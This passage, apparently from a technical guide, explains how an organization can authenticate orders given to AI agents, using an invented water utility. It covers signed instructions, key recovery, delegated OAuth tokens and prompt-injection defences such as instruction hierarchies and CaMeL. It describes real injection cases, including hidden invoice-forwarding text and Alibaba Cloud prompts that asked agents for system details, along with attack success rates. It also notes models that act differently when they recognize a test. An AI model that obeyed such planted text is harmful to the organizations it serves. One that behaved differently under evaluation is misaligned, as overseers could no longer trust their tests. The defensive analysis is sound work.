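Suppose the invented utility accepts copies of the record up to 15 minutes old for small payments, and its software fetched one at 9:55. If the personnel office removes a manager from the record at 10:00, the manager can still order small payments until 10:10. Blackburn and colleagues require a live lookup for a new payee, a changed bank account or a large sum, and the utility would also want one for public warnings.

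The record should also list what each role may order. At the utility, an accounts clerk may order a payment to an approved supplier but not a notice about water quality, while a shift engineer may order the notice but not the payment. The software looks up the sender's role and checks the requested act against this list, rather than relying on the model to judge whether the request seems reasonable for that role.

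### The fields of a signed instruction

Logging in proves who opened the session, but someone could still change an order afterwards or send it again. A *signed instruction* prevents this by putting the whole order under one signature. In this invented example, a clerk at the utility orders one payment to a supplier.

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Accounts clerk 07, key 2 | Use of a key that the record does not list for this clerk |
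| Recipient | The utility's payment agent | Redirection to another agent |
| Act | Pay once | Reuse of the signature for a different kind of act |
| Paying account | The utility's operating account | Alteration of the source of the money |
| Payee and bank account | Supplier 23, account ending 4410 | Alteration of the destination |
| Amount | 3,180.00 euros | Alteration of the sum |
| Invoice | Digest of invoice 5521 | Substitution of another invoice |
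| Issued and expires | 10:00 and 10:15 | Late use |
| One-time number | A long random number | Replay within the 15 minutes |
| Signature | Made with the clerk's private key over all the other fields | Alteration of any of them |

To produce the signature, software first computes a *digest*, a short string that changes completely if anyone changes a single character of the input:

digest = Hash(sender | recipient | act | paying account | payee | bank account | amount | invoice | issued | expires | one-time number)

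The clerk's device signs the digest. The receiving software recomputes the digest from the fields it received and uses the clerk's public key to check the signature against it. Both sides must write the fields the same way, because "3180" and "3,180.00" give different digests. Blackburn and colleagues therefore want fixed rules for field names, their order, decimals, currencies and timestamps.

If an attacker changes the bank account, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. If the attacker instead resends an unchanged copy of the order at 10:05, the signature is valid and the order hasn't expired, but the payment software rejects the copy because it has already recorded the one-time number. After 10:15 the software would reject the copy as expired, so it can delete the number. Even if all 400 of the utility's daily acts arrived as signed orders, spread evenly over an eight-hour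 day, the software would have to store only about 13 numbers at a time.

The one-time number does not protect against an attacker who sends the copy to a different agent, because that agent has never seen the number and would treat the order as new. The recipient field prevents this, because the second agent can see that the order is addressed to another agent. The signature must cover this field, or the attacker could change the recipient.

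A passkey normally signs a login challenge, but a service can include the payment order's digest in the challenge so that the same touch of the device signs the payment. European payment rules already require a similar link between the authentication code and the specific amount and payee. The weakness is that the device's own prompt usually shows the website's name and not the payee, so the clerk has to trust that the page displays the order the device is signing.

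Emails, chats and phone calls don't normally carry these fields, so the utility can treat any such message as a request to draft an order. The agent fills in the fields, and the person named as sender opens the draft on the utility's own signing page, reads it and signs. If an email is forged, the real manager sees a draft they don't recognize and can decline it. An order from another agent has to arrive already signed by a person.

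Since nobody will sign 400 drafts a day, a manager can sign a standing instruction for routine work, for example to pay matching invoices from approved suppliers, within the usual limits, until the end of the month. This saves labour but provides weaker evidence, because the signature covers a class of payments and the manager has not seen the individual ones.

### Recovery, new keys and calling back

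The weakest point is the procedure for replacing lost keys. An attacker who can't get past a passkey can claim to have a new phone and ask the organization to enrol a new key. If the organization agrees, the attacker can sign as that person and pass every later check. Meta's support assistant gave intruders this kind of opening, and the SEC's intruder got in through a password reset.

Recovery therefore has to be at least as hard as logging in. Blackburn and colleagues say that an organization can't treat a weaker fallback as equivalent to a strong approval just because both happen in the same app. They also warn that a one-time enrolment code for an agent is only as good as the channel that delivers it, which must identify the right recipient. A code for a person depends on its delivery channel in the same way.

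At the utility, each person who can order payments or notices would enrol two keys in person at the start and lock one away. Someone who loses both would come to the office with identification, or a manager who knows them would vouch for them. The system would alert the person's existing devices and contacts, and the new key could not order payments or notices for a day. That delay is a nuisance for payments and could be dangerous for public notices, so the utility needs more than one engineer who can order notices. Phones often copy passkeys to the owner's Apple or Google account, which the utility can't stop someone from recovering through Apple's or Google's own procedure. Hardware keys that nobody can copy are therefore the better choice for these few roles.

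The agent should have no part in recovery. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five language models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked the models to devise a test that would tell a developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused, and ChatGPT set questions but said that good answers could not prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the researchers had prepared the answers from public information and general engineering knowledge. When asked, Qwen and Mistral said the new status gave the user no extra access. The danger comes when an application stores a model's "verified" as a fact that other software relies on.

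If a signature is missing or an order looks odd, the organization can fall back on calling the supposed sender at a number already on file. ThePrint lists callbacks to pre-verified numbers among best practices against deepfakes, along with "safe words" that colleagues agree on in advance. A callback works against fake caller ID because the organization chooses the number and places the call itself. It must never use a number from the message, because an accomplice posing as a lawyer could answer and vouch for a fake chief executive. At Arup, a check with head office exposed the fraud, but only after the money had gone.

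The person calling should ask the sender to state the payee and amount instead of reading them out for the sender to confirm. Callbacks also fail if an attacker has taken over the phone number, as the SEC's intruder did, or has persuaded someone to change the number on file. A desk line or switchboard is safer than a mobile, and changing a contact number requires as much care as enrolling a key. Calling about one act in a hundred would mean four calls a day at the utility, which its staff could manage.

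### The Authority Protocol

Most organizations spread the answers to the four questions across a personnel system, a bank mandate and various software permissions. Blackburn and colleagues propose bringing them together in the Authority Protocol, which centres on one versioned record of who may act for the organization, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits, for how long, and with whose agreement. The record covers both people and agents. All of an agent's authority comes from a person whom the record allows to delegate, and it is narrower than that person's own. Each change adds an entry and leaves the old ones in place, so an investigator can establish what an agent was allowed to do on any past date.

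In their example, a finance director, Jane, may approve vendor payments up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She authorizes a procurement agent to pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and the agent may not delegate this authority. For a $3,800 invoice, the software computes a digest of the exact payment and reserves the sum so that a simultaneous request can't spend it. It then issues a single-use credential that is valid only for this payment and one receiving service, and expires within seconds or minutes. The program that connects to the bank recomputes the digest from the instruction it is about to send. It sends the instruction only if ten conditions hold, including that the digests match, the authority is current and the credential is unused.

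When the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, Jane and a second person must approve that exact payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limit for the next payment. If someone changes the vendor's bank account after the first approval, the digest changes and the approval no longer counts.

The advantage of a single record is that an amendment reaches agents as well as people. But it also attracts attackers, since anyone who can edit it can grant themselves any authority. Blackburn and colleagues concede that some compromises of the systems that issue its credentials would defeat their design. Existing payment networks don't generally accept those credentials, so the protection depends on a connecting program that every payment has to pass through. A thief with the online banking password could bypass that program, much as Cline's intruder bypassed the company's release process.

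The paper reports no trial of its proposal, which comes from a company with a product to sell. An organization could adopt the main idea without the product. The utility has few enough roles to keep a versioned table of them. The personnel and finance offices would have to change the table together, and the policy check would read it before each act.

### Valid signatures on doubtful orders

A signature proves that someone used a key, but not that the key's owner understood the order, agreed with it or was even holding the device. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes part of this point, noting that keys prove possession but don't authenticate the person operating them. It proposes tying each agent to its owner's biometrics, such as a face or fingerprint. This would help against a thief using the owner's phone, but an employee who signs under threat, or without reading,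 would still pass the check.

Suppose clerk 07 at the utility signs a forged invoice for 3,180 euros without looking at it. The clerk is genuine, still employed and entitled to order the payment, and nobody has altered the order. The answer to all four questions is yes, so the payment goes through. Blackburn and colleagues list deception, coercion and collusion among the risks that their protocol does not remove. The utility can reduce the damage by limiting each role's powers and requiring a second approver for larger sums. It should also give staff a way to disown an order quickly without fear of punishment. Investigators can conclude from the log that clerk 07's key was used to sign the order at 10:00, but not that clerk 07 wanted to pay the supplier.

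Two managers can also sign contradictory orders that each is entitled to give. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces part of the difficulty to AI assistants usually being designed for a single user. The standard chat format has one "user" role, so two managers' messages can reach the model as if one person had changed their mind. Signatures would at least distinguish the managers, but they can't determine whose order prevails. Following the latest order would favor whoever signs last, and letting the model choose would give it a power that nobody delegated to it.

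The organization has to settle such conflicts in advance in its authority record, and the right rule depends on the act. If the utility's finance manager orders a payment and the purchasing manager orders the agent to withhold it, a delay does little harm, so either should be able to stop the payment. Delay is much more harmful if the head of water quality orders a warning to boil tap water and the head of operations forbids it. The utility might let the head of water quality publish the warning alone but require both managers' approval to withdraw it. An attacker who obtained that one key could then publish a false alarm, but requiring both signatures could leave people drinking contaminated water while the managers argued.

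An order that another agent relays is harder to verify. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that attackers can pose as trusted agents where the connection lacks strong authentication. But authenticating the relaying agent isn't enough, as the payment from Grok's wallet showed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegations. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, handles a single delegation well. The paper stresses that each delegation must narrow the permitted acts, a rule known as *attenuation*. A receiving agent can't enforce this rule if it sees only the last delegation.

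The utility can avoid the problem when a person knows the exact order in advance. A shift engineer who wants a particular pump signs an instruction addressed to the ordering agent, and any agents in between relay it. If one of them changes the model or quantity, the signature check fails. When the engineer instead asks an agent to find a suitable pump, there is no exact order to sign yet, so the ordering agent should send the finished draft back to the engineer for signature, unless a standing instruction covers the purchase. If a contractor's agent says "your engineer has approved this," the ordering agent should ask the engineer rather than treat the message as approval.

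## Keeping what the agent reads from becoming an instruction

Suppose a manager at the fictional water utility has signed a standing instruction to pay matching invoices from approved suppliers. The signature is valid, and the manager is authorized to give the instruction. The agent must still read each invoice, which an outsider wrote, to find the amount owed. If the model treats a sentence in the invoice as an instruction, a properly authenticated task can lead to a payment or public notice that nobody at the utility requested.

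There are two main defences. Developers train models to rank sources of instruction, so that text in a web page or an invoice carries no authority. Engineers can also build the system so that outside text can't determine which action the agent takes, even if the model accepts all of that text as true. The utility needs both, because training makes the agent less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't rule it out, and the engineering doesn't stop an outsider from supplying false facts.

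### Two cases from late 2026

On October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud that targeted people and email agents at the same time. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's report on the fraud, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails. They typically went to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the target organization, added a fake reply chain and mentioned a 10 percent discount that was about to expire.

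The emails also contained a hidden instruction for any email agent to forward the message, with its PDF, to an accounts payable address. The attacker had shrunk the text to zero size and written it in characters that mail programs don't display. The address was on the target's domain, so a rule against sending mail outside the organization would not have stopped the agent. The accounts staff would also be more likely to trust an invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox than one from a stranger.

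Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognized the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent gives no example of an agent that forwarded the invoice or a company that paid it, so the case is evidence of what attackers are trying but not of how well it works.

Their aims seem to be changing. Scholten and Filar wrote in June that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing were meant to make security tools classify a malicious email as safe (*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, 2026). The October emails were meant to make an agent act. Zscaler also found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Mascellino reported in October that Barracuda, another security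 company, had found phishing emails written for both people and AI assistants (*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026).

Trent recommends removing invisible characters before a model reads an email. This is easy and would have removed the hidden instruction in the October emails, but it doesn't stop commands written in visible text. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reported an attack that misled a summarizer with a made-up conversation that anyone could read.

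In the second case, the instructions came from the real service. At the start of December, a developer using an AI agent to query Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, began to get errors instead of answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of the responses contained a long block of instructions in English addressed to the agent. The agent was to send back the computer's login name, its internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and permitted tools, none of which the queries required.

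The developer sent nothing and investigated where the text came from. He repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the server's certificate, which proves that a connection leads to the site it names, was valid. The text appeared only when a request included the exact identifying string of Alibaba Cloud's official tool. He ran these checks on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop using this form of countermeasure. There is no evidence that any agent complied.

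Authentication worked correctly here, but it didn't help. Alibaba Cloud, the service the developer's agent was using, could refuse a query or report a missing detail, but it had no right to give the agent a new task. The same is true of the invented utility's bank and its suppliers' ordering systems. If one of them responds to a payment request by asking for the agent's instructions, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a member of staff.

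### Training models to rank their sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set out the first defence in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The rules set by the organization that deploys the model rank highest, the user's request comes next, and text that a tool returns ranks lowest. When two sources conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

To teach a model this ranking, the researchers created examples of conflicts. They might take an email that a user wants summarized and insert a sentence that orders the model to do something else. They then trained the model to give the summary it would have written without that sentence. They also included examples in which a lower-ranked request fits the higher-ranked rules, such as a customer asking a shop's AI assistant to reply in Spanish, because a model trained only on conflicts would learn to refuse too many requests.

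The ranking helps only if the model tracks where each piece of text came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake a web page's command for a user's. The model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because principals often refer agents to documents for instructions. If an engineer tells the utility's agent to follow the ordering steps in a pump manual, the model has to judge which sentences the request covers, and an attacker can write a sentence that appears to be one of them.

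### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker could write one part of the material it was reading, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. To succeed, the attacker's text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

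The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 percent of attempts. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Successful attacks also carried over from one model to another. The researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44 and 81 percent succeeded. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models after minor changes. An attacker can therefore write an attack that works on a strong model and expect it to work on many others, without knowing which model the utility uses.

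Attackers in the competition saw the agent's whole conversation with the user and knew which action to aim for, advantages they would seldom have in practice. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the contestants could not follow up after seeing the agent's reply, as a real attacker can. The organizers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. In a later test of the model Kimi K2, switching it on reduced successful attacks from 35 to 30 percent.

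Scores had improved a lot by July, when Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a fixed benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier (2026) quotes the figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 2.6 percent against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 16.5 percent against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. The table compares three models for which he gives both the single-attempt rate and the rate within 15 attempts. The last column shows the calculated 15-attempt rate if each attempt were independent.

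| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The calculation uses the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 5, if the 15 attempts were independent and each had a 0.2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0 percent. The measured rate is 2.0 percent. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15 percent, the lowest that rounds to 0.2, would give 2.2 percent. All three models show a gap in the same direction, so the attempts are probably not independent.

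The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. For example, if attacks never work in 29 of 30 situations and each attempt has a 6 percent chance in the last one, the average success rate for one attempt is 0.2 percent. With fifteen attempts, at least one succeeds about 60 percent of the time in the weak situation and never in the rest, so the overall rate is 2.0 percent. These invented numbers reproduce the measured rates, but other combinations would too.

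That is good for most users of the model, but an attacker who tried 100 times in the weak situation would almost certainly succeed. The utility can't tell from an average rate whether its invoice reader is one of the 29 or the exception. Sending another invoice takes an attacker almost no effort, and the utility's staff may never notice the failed attempts.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

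Some observers think developers have nearly solved the problem. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. This result required Auto Mode, a setting that adds one safeguard around the model to scan incoming material for hidden instructions and another to block dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attackers succeeded 3.7 percent of the time.

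On that unprotected test, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, with a failure rate of 0.93 percent. On the July benchmark, its failure rate was 5.9 percent within 15 attempts, about three times that of Opus 5. An organization that chose a model by one of these tests could pick the weaker one for its own work. Zero failures in 129 scenarios could also be partly luck. Even if the protected agent would fail in 2.3 percent of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no failures about one time in twenty.

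A fixed benchmark also doesn't measure how attackers adapt when an attack fails, though it allows fair comparisons because every model faces the same attacks. The July benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, and replaced an older one that Claude models had almost stopped failing. Gray Swan gave developers the competition attacks on their own models to help them improve, so a later model may score better partly because it was exposed to similar attacks.

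An adaptive attacker studies a defence and revises the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although researchers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority. Gray Swan's Shade, an automated adaptive attacker, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, VentureBeat reported. Safeguards reduced that to 2.09 percent. On the fixed benchmark, the same model had failed on only 0.5 percent of single attempts. The tests use different scenarios, so the adaptive attacks may not account for the whole difference.

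The agent's environment can matter even more. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported in February, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The utility's agent reads email and operates other companies' websites, so a good score in the coding tests would be weak evidence that it is safe.

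A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Those audits looked for misaligned behaviour in general, and nobody has shown that this awareness lowers injection scores. The possibility is still a reason for the utility to test its own agent with ordinary-looking invoices.

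Schneier, a security researcher, thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One commenter objected that the paper Schneier relied on deals with users who talk a model out of its own rules, and that future models might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The commenter may be right about future models, but David C's advice to plan for a successful attack still holds for current ones.

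Developers have replaced several of the models in these tests. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the July benchmark, and in November it released a successor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in September. Before connecting a model to a bank account, the utility should therefore check the developer's current safety report for that exact version.

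The most useful figure in such a report is the success rate of adaptive attackers after many attempts, in a setting like the agent's own and with the same safeguards. A low rate for direct injection, in which the attacker types to the model, is less relevant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 seldom failed in that test but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

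### Separating the plan from the data

The second defence assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, so it keeps untrusted text from influencing the agent's choice of actions. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs based on their results. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models and uses ordinary software to control both.

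One model plans. It sees the principal's request and the list of tools, but never an invoice, an email or a web page. At the invented utility, it would read the manager's standing instruction and write a short program for each invoice. For invoice 5521 from supplier 23, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = open_invoice(5521)
amount  = read_number(invoice, "total due")
order   = find_purchase_order(invoice = 5521, supplier = 23)
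account = supplier_file(23, "bank account")
if amount == order.total:
    pay(account, amount)
```

The system then carries out the program in these steps:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. Only the interpreter can call the tools.
2. At the second line, the interpreter gives the invoice to another model, which has no tools. This model must return the kind of value that the program asks for, in this case a number.
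3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin. The amount came from an outsider's invoice, and the bank account came from the utility's supplier file.
4. When the program combines values, the result carries the labels of everything that went into it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy check compares the labels with fixed rules and allows or refuses the call.

The labelling in the fourth step follows a simple rule, in which *f* is any operation on the values *x* and *y*, and the symbol ∪ joins two sets of labels:

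origin(f(x, y)) = origin(x) ∪ origin(y)

The result of a calculation keeps the labels of every value used in it, so if the program adds an outsider's delivery charge to a price from the utility's own contract, the total carries both labels. The utility could then allow a payment only if every label on the bank account is on a short list of trusted origins, such as the manager or the supplier file.

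Suppose invoice 5521 contains a hidden instruction to publish a warning about the tap water. The model that reads the invoice may be completely misled by it, but that model can return only a number. The program has no line that publishes anything, and the planning model, which could have written one, never received the invoice. At worst, the hidden instruction can produce a wrong amount, and the payment goes ahead only if that amount equals the total on the purchase order.

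The design separates commands from data in the system as a whole, a separation David C thinks language models may never have internally. Surapani and colleagues describe the same idea as a check against two records. One shows who passed authority to whom, which establishes what the agent may do for the manager. The other shows where each piece of content came from, which establishes whether the agent may treat the text that prompted an act as an instruction.

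The design would have blocked the hidden order in the October emails if the controller had asked for a summary of the inbox. The plan would have been to read the messages, summarize them and display the result, with no step that forwards mail. Alibaba Cloud's prompt would also have had no effect on such an agent, because a plan to look up a bill has no step that collects and sends the computer's login name. The program would have received an unexpected response and stopped.

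### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77 percent of them with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as much text in its model calls, which makes it slower and more expensive. If the utility's 400 daily acts were as hard as those tasks, the seven-point gap would leave staff with 28 more failures to handle each day.

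The loss is greatest when an agent can't know what to do until it has read something. An engineer might write, "Do what the contractor asks in today's email." No planner can turn this into a program without seeing the email, and an agent that obeyed the email could be made to do anything the contractor wrote. CaMeL can't complete such a task, by design. The engineer has to read the email and tell the agent which requests to carry out.

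Routine work suffers less because the utility pays every matching invoice in much the same way. A person could review the program above once, and the agent could reuse it every day with a new invoice number, without running the planning model. A handful of reviewed programs might cover most of the utility's payments, orders and notices. The engineers could keep a more flexible agent for research and drafting, with no credentials to publish or pay.

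Later designs try to recover some of the flexibility. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES as using information flow control (rules about where data may go, based on labels) to prevent indirect injection. Its planner can keep making decisions during the task. Outside text stays hidden behind a variable name until the planner retrieves it. After the planner reads the text, the system treats its later choices as influenced by an outsider and blocks the tools reserved for trusted choices. The agent can still adapt to what it reads, as long as it no longer needs those tools.

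Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), had the planner write out all the steps and alternatives before the agent saw any outside content. Their agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models, which would be a large loss for general office work. The utility can avoid much of this loss by connecting its agent to the bank and to suppliers through interfaces made for programs rather than screens.

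### Poisoned values and chosen branches

An attacker who can't change the plan can still change the data it uses. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker replaces the address in the notes, the agent still follows the user's plan but sends the document to the wrong person. Separating the plan from the data doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs its labels and a rule about who may receive the document.

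Invoice fraud needs no injected instruction either. If the utility's program copied the bank account from the invoice, a thief could print their own account number on a convincing fake invoice. The model would read the number correctly, the interpreter would correctly label it as an outsider's value, and the payment would go through unless a rule refused accounts with that label. The engineers have to write that rule and decide what happens when a genuine supplier changes banks, because the rule will refuse the new account too.

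The thief could use the supplier file to get around the rule. If the utility lets its agent update the file when a supplier emails new bank details, the thief can send such an email first and the invoice a week later. If the system labels everything in the file as the utility's own data, it will then trust the thief's account number. The system must therefore keep the outsider's label on the stored number until a member of staff has verified the number. The utility must still check the payee before paying, because the label shows only where the number came from and who approved it, and the number can still be wrong.

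Outside data can also determine which of the actions already in the plan are carried out. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. At the utility, an engineer might approve a program that publishes a warning to boil tap water if a laboratory report shows bacteria above the legal limit. Anyone who can get a forged report into the system can then trigger a false warning. Labels help if the interpreter applies them to the condition as well as the warning's text. The utility could then accept only results signed by the laboratory, or have the program alert an engineer when a result arrives by ordinary email.

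Free text is the hardest value to control because, unlike a number, it can contain any claim. If the agent writes a service notice from a contractor's email about a burst main, the plan to publish a notice may be correct while the notice repeats a false claim from the email. CaMeL does not try to stop a hostile document from distorting a summary of that document. A model that resists planted commands is less likely to let the email dictate the wording, but it cannot determine which streets have lost water. For public notices, the utility can have the agent fill in a fixed template with the street, start time and expected repair time, all taken from the engineers' own records.

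## Issuing credentials with limited authority

If a hostile invoice gets past the defences described so far, the damage depends on what the agent's credentials permit. Organizations commonly give agents credentials in one of five ways, listed roughly from worst to best.

| Credential | What a thief gets | What the log shows | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Everything the account can do, often including changing the password | The account's name, whoever used it | Change the password and tell everyone who needs it |
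| Long-lived key | Everything the key permits, until it expires or someone cancels it | The key's name, whoever presented it | Cancel the key and replace every stored copy |
| The user's own session | Everything the user can do in that service while the session lasts | The user, as if they had acted in person | End the session, which also logs the user out |
| Delegated token | A few kinds of act at one service, for minutes | Both the principal and the agent | Stop issuing tokens and let the last one expire |
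| Broker that holds the credential | No credential for the outside service | The agent's request and what the broker did | Close the agent's access to the broker |

Many organizations use methods near the top of this table. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9 percent give agents their own identities.

Suppose the staff of the fictional water utility share its social media password with the agent, and a false notice appears on the account. The platform's log shows only that the account posted it, so it could have come from any of the staff, the agent or an outsider. Changing the password locks out an outsider, but it also locks out whoever has to post the correction until they get the new password.

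A long-lived key can at least belong to the agent alone. But NIST points out that an API key (a string that a program presents in place of a password) gives broad access to a service and can't restrict the agent to particular functions. The intruder who published the false Cline release used a long-lived credential.

It is debatable whether an agent is better off with a user's session than with a key. The session usually expires sooner and can't do more than the user can, but it makes the log less reliable because the agent's acts are recorded as the user's. NIST warns about this problem where employees run agents under their own accounts. If clerk 07 at the utility denies having ordered a payment, the bank can't tell from its records whether the clerk or the agent ordered it.

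### How token exchange works

A *delegated credential* names the agent and the principal it acts for, and states what the principal delegated. One way to issue it is token exchange, in which a program hands in one token and receives another, usually for a narrower purpose. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020, RFC 8693) defines this extension of OAuth.

The standard allows both impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell the agent from the user. In delegation, the token names both the user and the agent. The server that issues the tokens decides which kind to use, so an organization buying a product with "OAuth support" should ask whether its logs will show the agent.

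At the utility, the finance manager has signed a standing instruction to pay matching invoices, and at 10:00 the payment agent needs a token.

1. The agent connects to the utility's token service, which OAuth calls an authorization server, and proves its own identity. If the service skipped this step, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.
2. The agent sends a *subject token*, which identifies the principal. The standard doesn't prescribe its form, so the utility could use the manager's signed standing instruction.
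3. The agent also sends an *actor token*, which identifies the agent itself, and states which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
4. The token service validates both tokens and applies the utility's rules. It checks, for example, that the manager still holds the role and that the standing instruction hasn't expired.
5. The token service signs a new token and returns it with its lifetime in seconds. If it grants less than the agent asked for, it must state what it granted.
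6. The agent presents the new token with each payment request until the token expires, and then repeats the exchange.

The new token might contain these fields, with invented values:

```
{
  "iss": "utility-token-service",
  "sub": "finance-manager-02",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-broker",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supplier_payment",
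    "payees": "approved-suppliers",
    "max_per_payment": "5000.00",
    "max_per_day": "20000.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }],
  "iat": 1796637600,
  "exp": 1796638200,
  "jti": "7c1e90b4",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "digest-of-payment-agent-public-key" }
}
```

The `sub` field names the principal, and `act` names the agent acting for that principal. The `aud` field names the audience, the only service that should accept the token. Here that service is a payment broker, a program at the utility that holds the bank credential. The token's *scope*, meaning the acts, targets and amounts it permits, takes up two fields. OAuth's own `scope` field holds only short labels, so the limits on payees and amounts go in a second field, defined by a later extension called Rich Authorization Requests.

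The times are in seconds from the start of 1970. The expiry time, `exp`, is 600 seconds after the time of issue, `iat`, so the token stops working at 10:10. An investigator can use the identifier in `jti` to match a payment to the exchange that produced the token. The last field contains a digest of the agent's public key.

An organization can follow the standard and still issue more authority than it meant to. If a request names several services and several scopes, the agent is asking for every scope at every service. For example, a token for paying and publishing at both the payment broker and the website would cover four combinations, when the agent only needs to pay through the broker and publish on the website. The utility should issue a separate token for each service.

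Token exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the manager withdraws the standing instruction at 10:01, the agent's token keeps working until 10:10 unless the utility has built a way to pass on the revocation. The token service could issue a refresh token, which lets an agent renew its access even when the original credential is no longer valid. The utility doesn't need one, because its agent can repeat the exchange, and the token service checks the standing instruction each time.

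### Tokens that only their holder can use

Anyone with a copy of an ordinary token can use it. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) requires the agent to prove with every request that it holds a particular private key.

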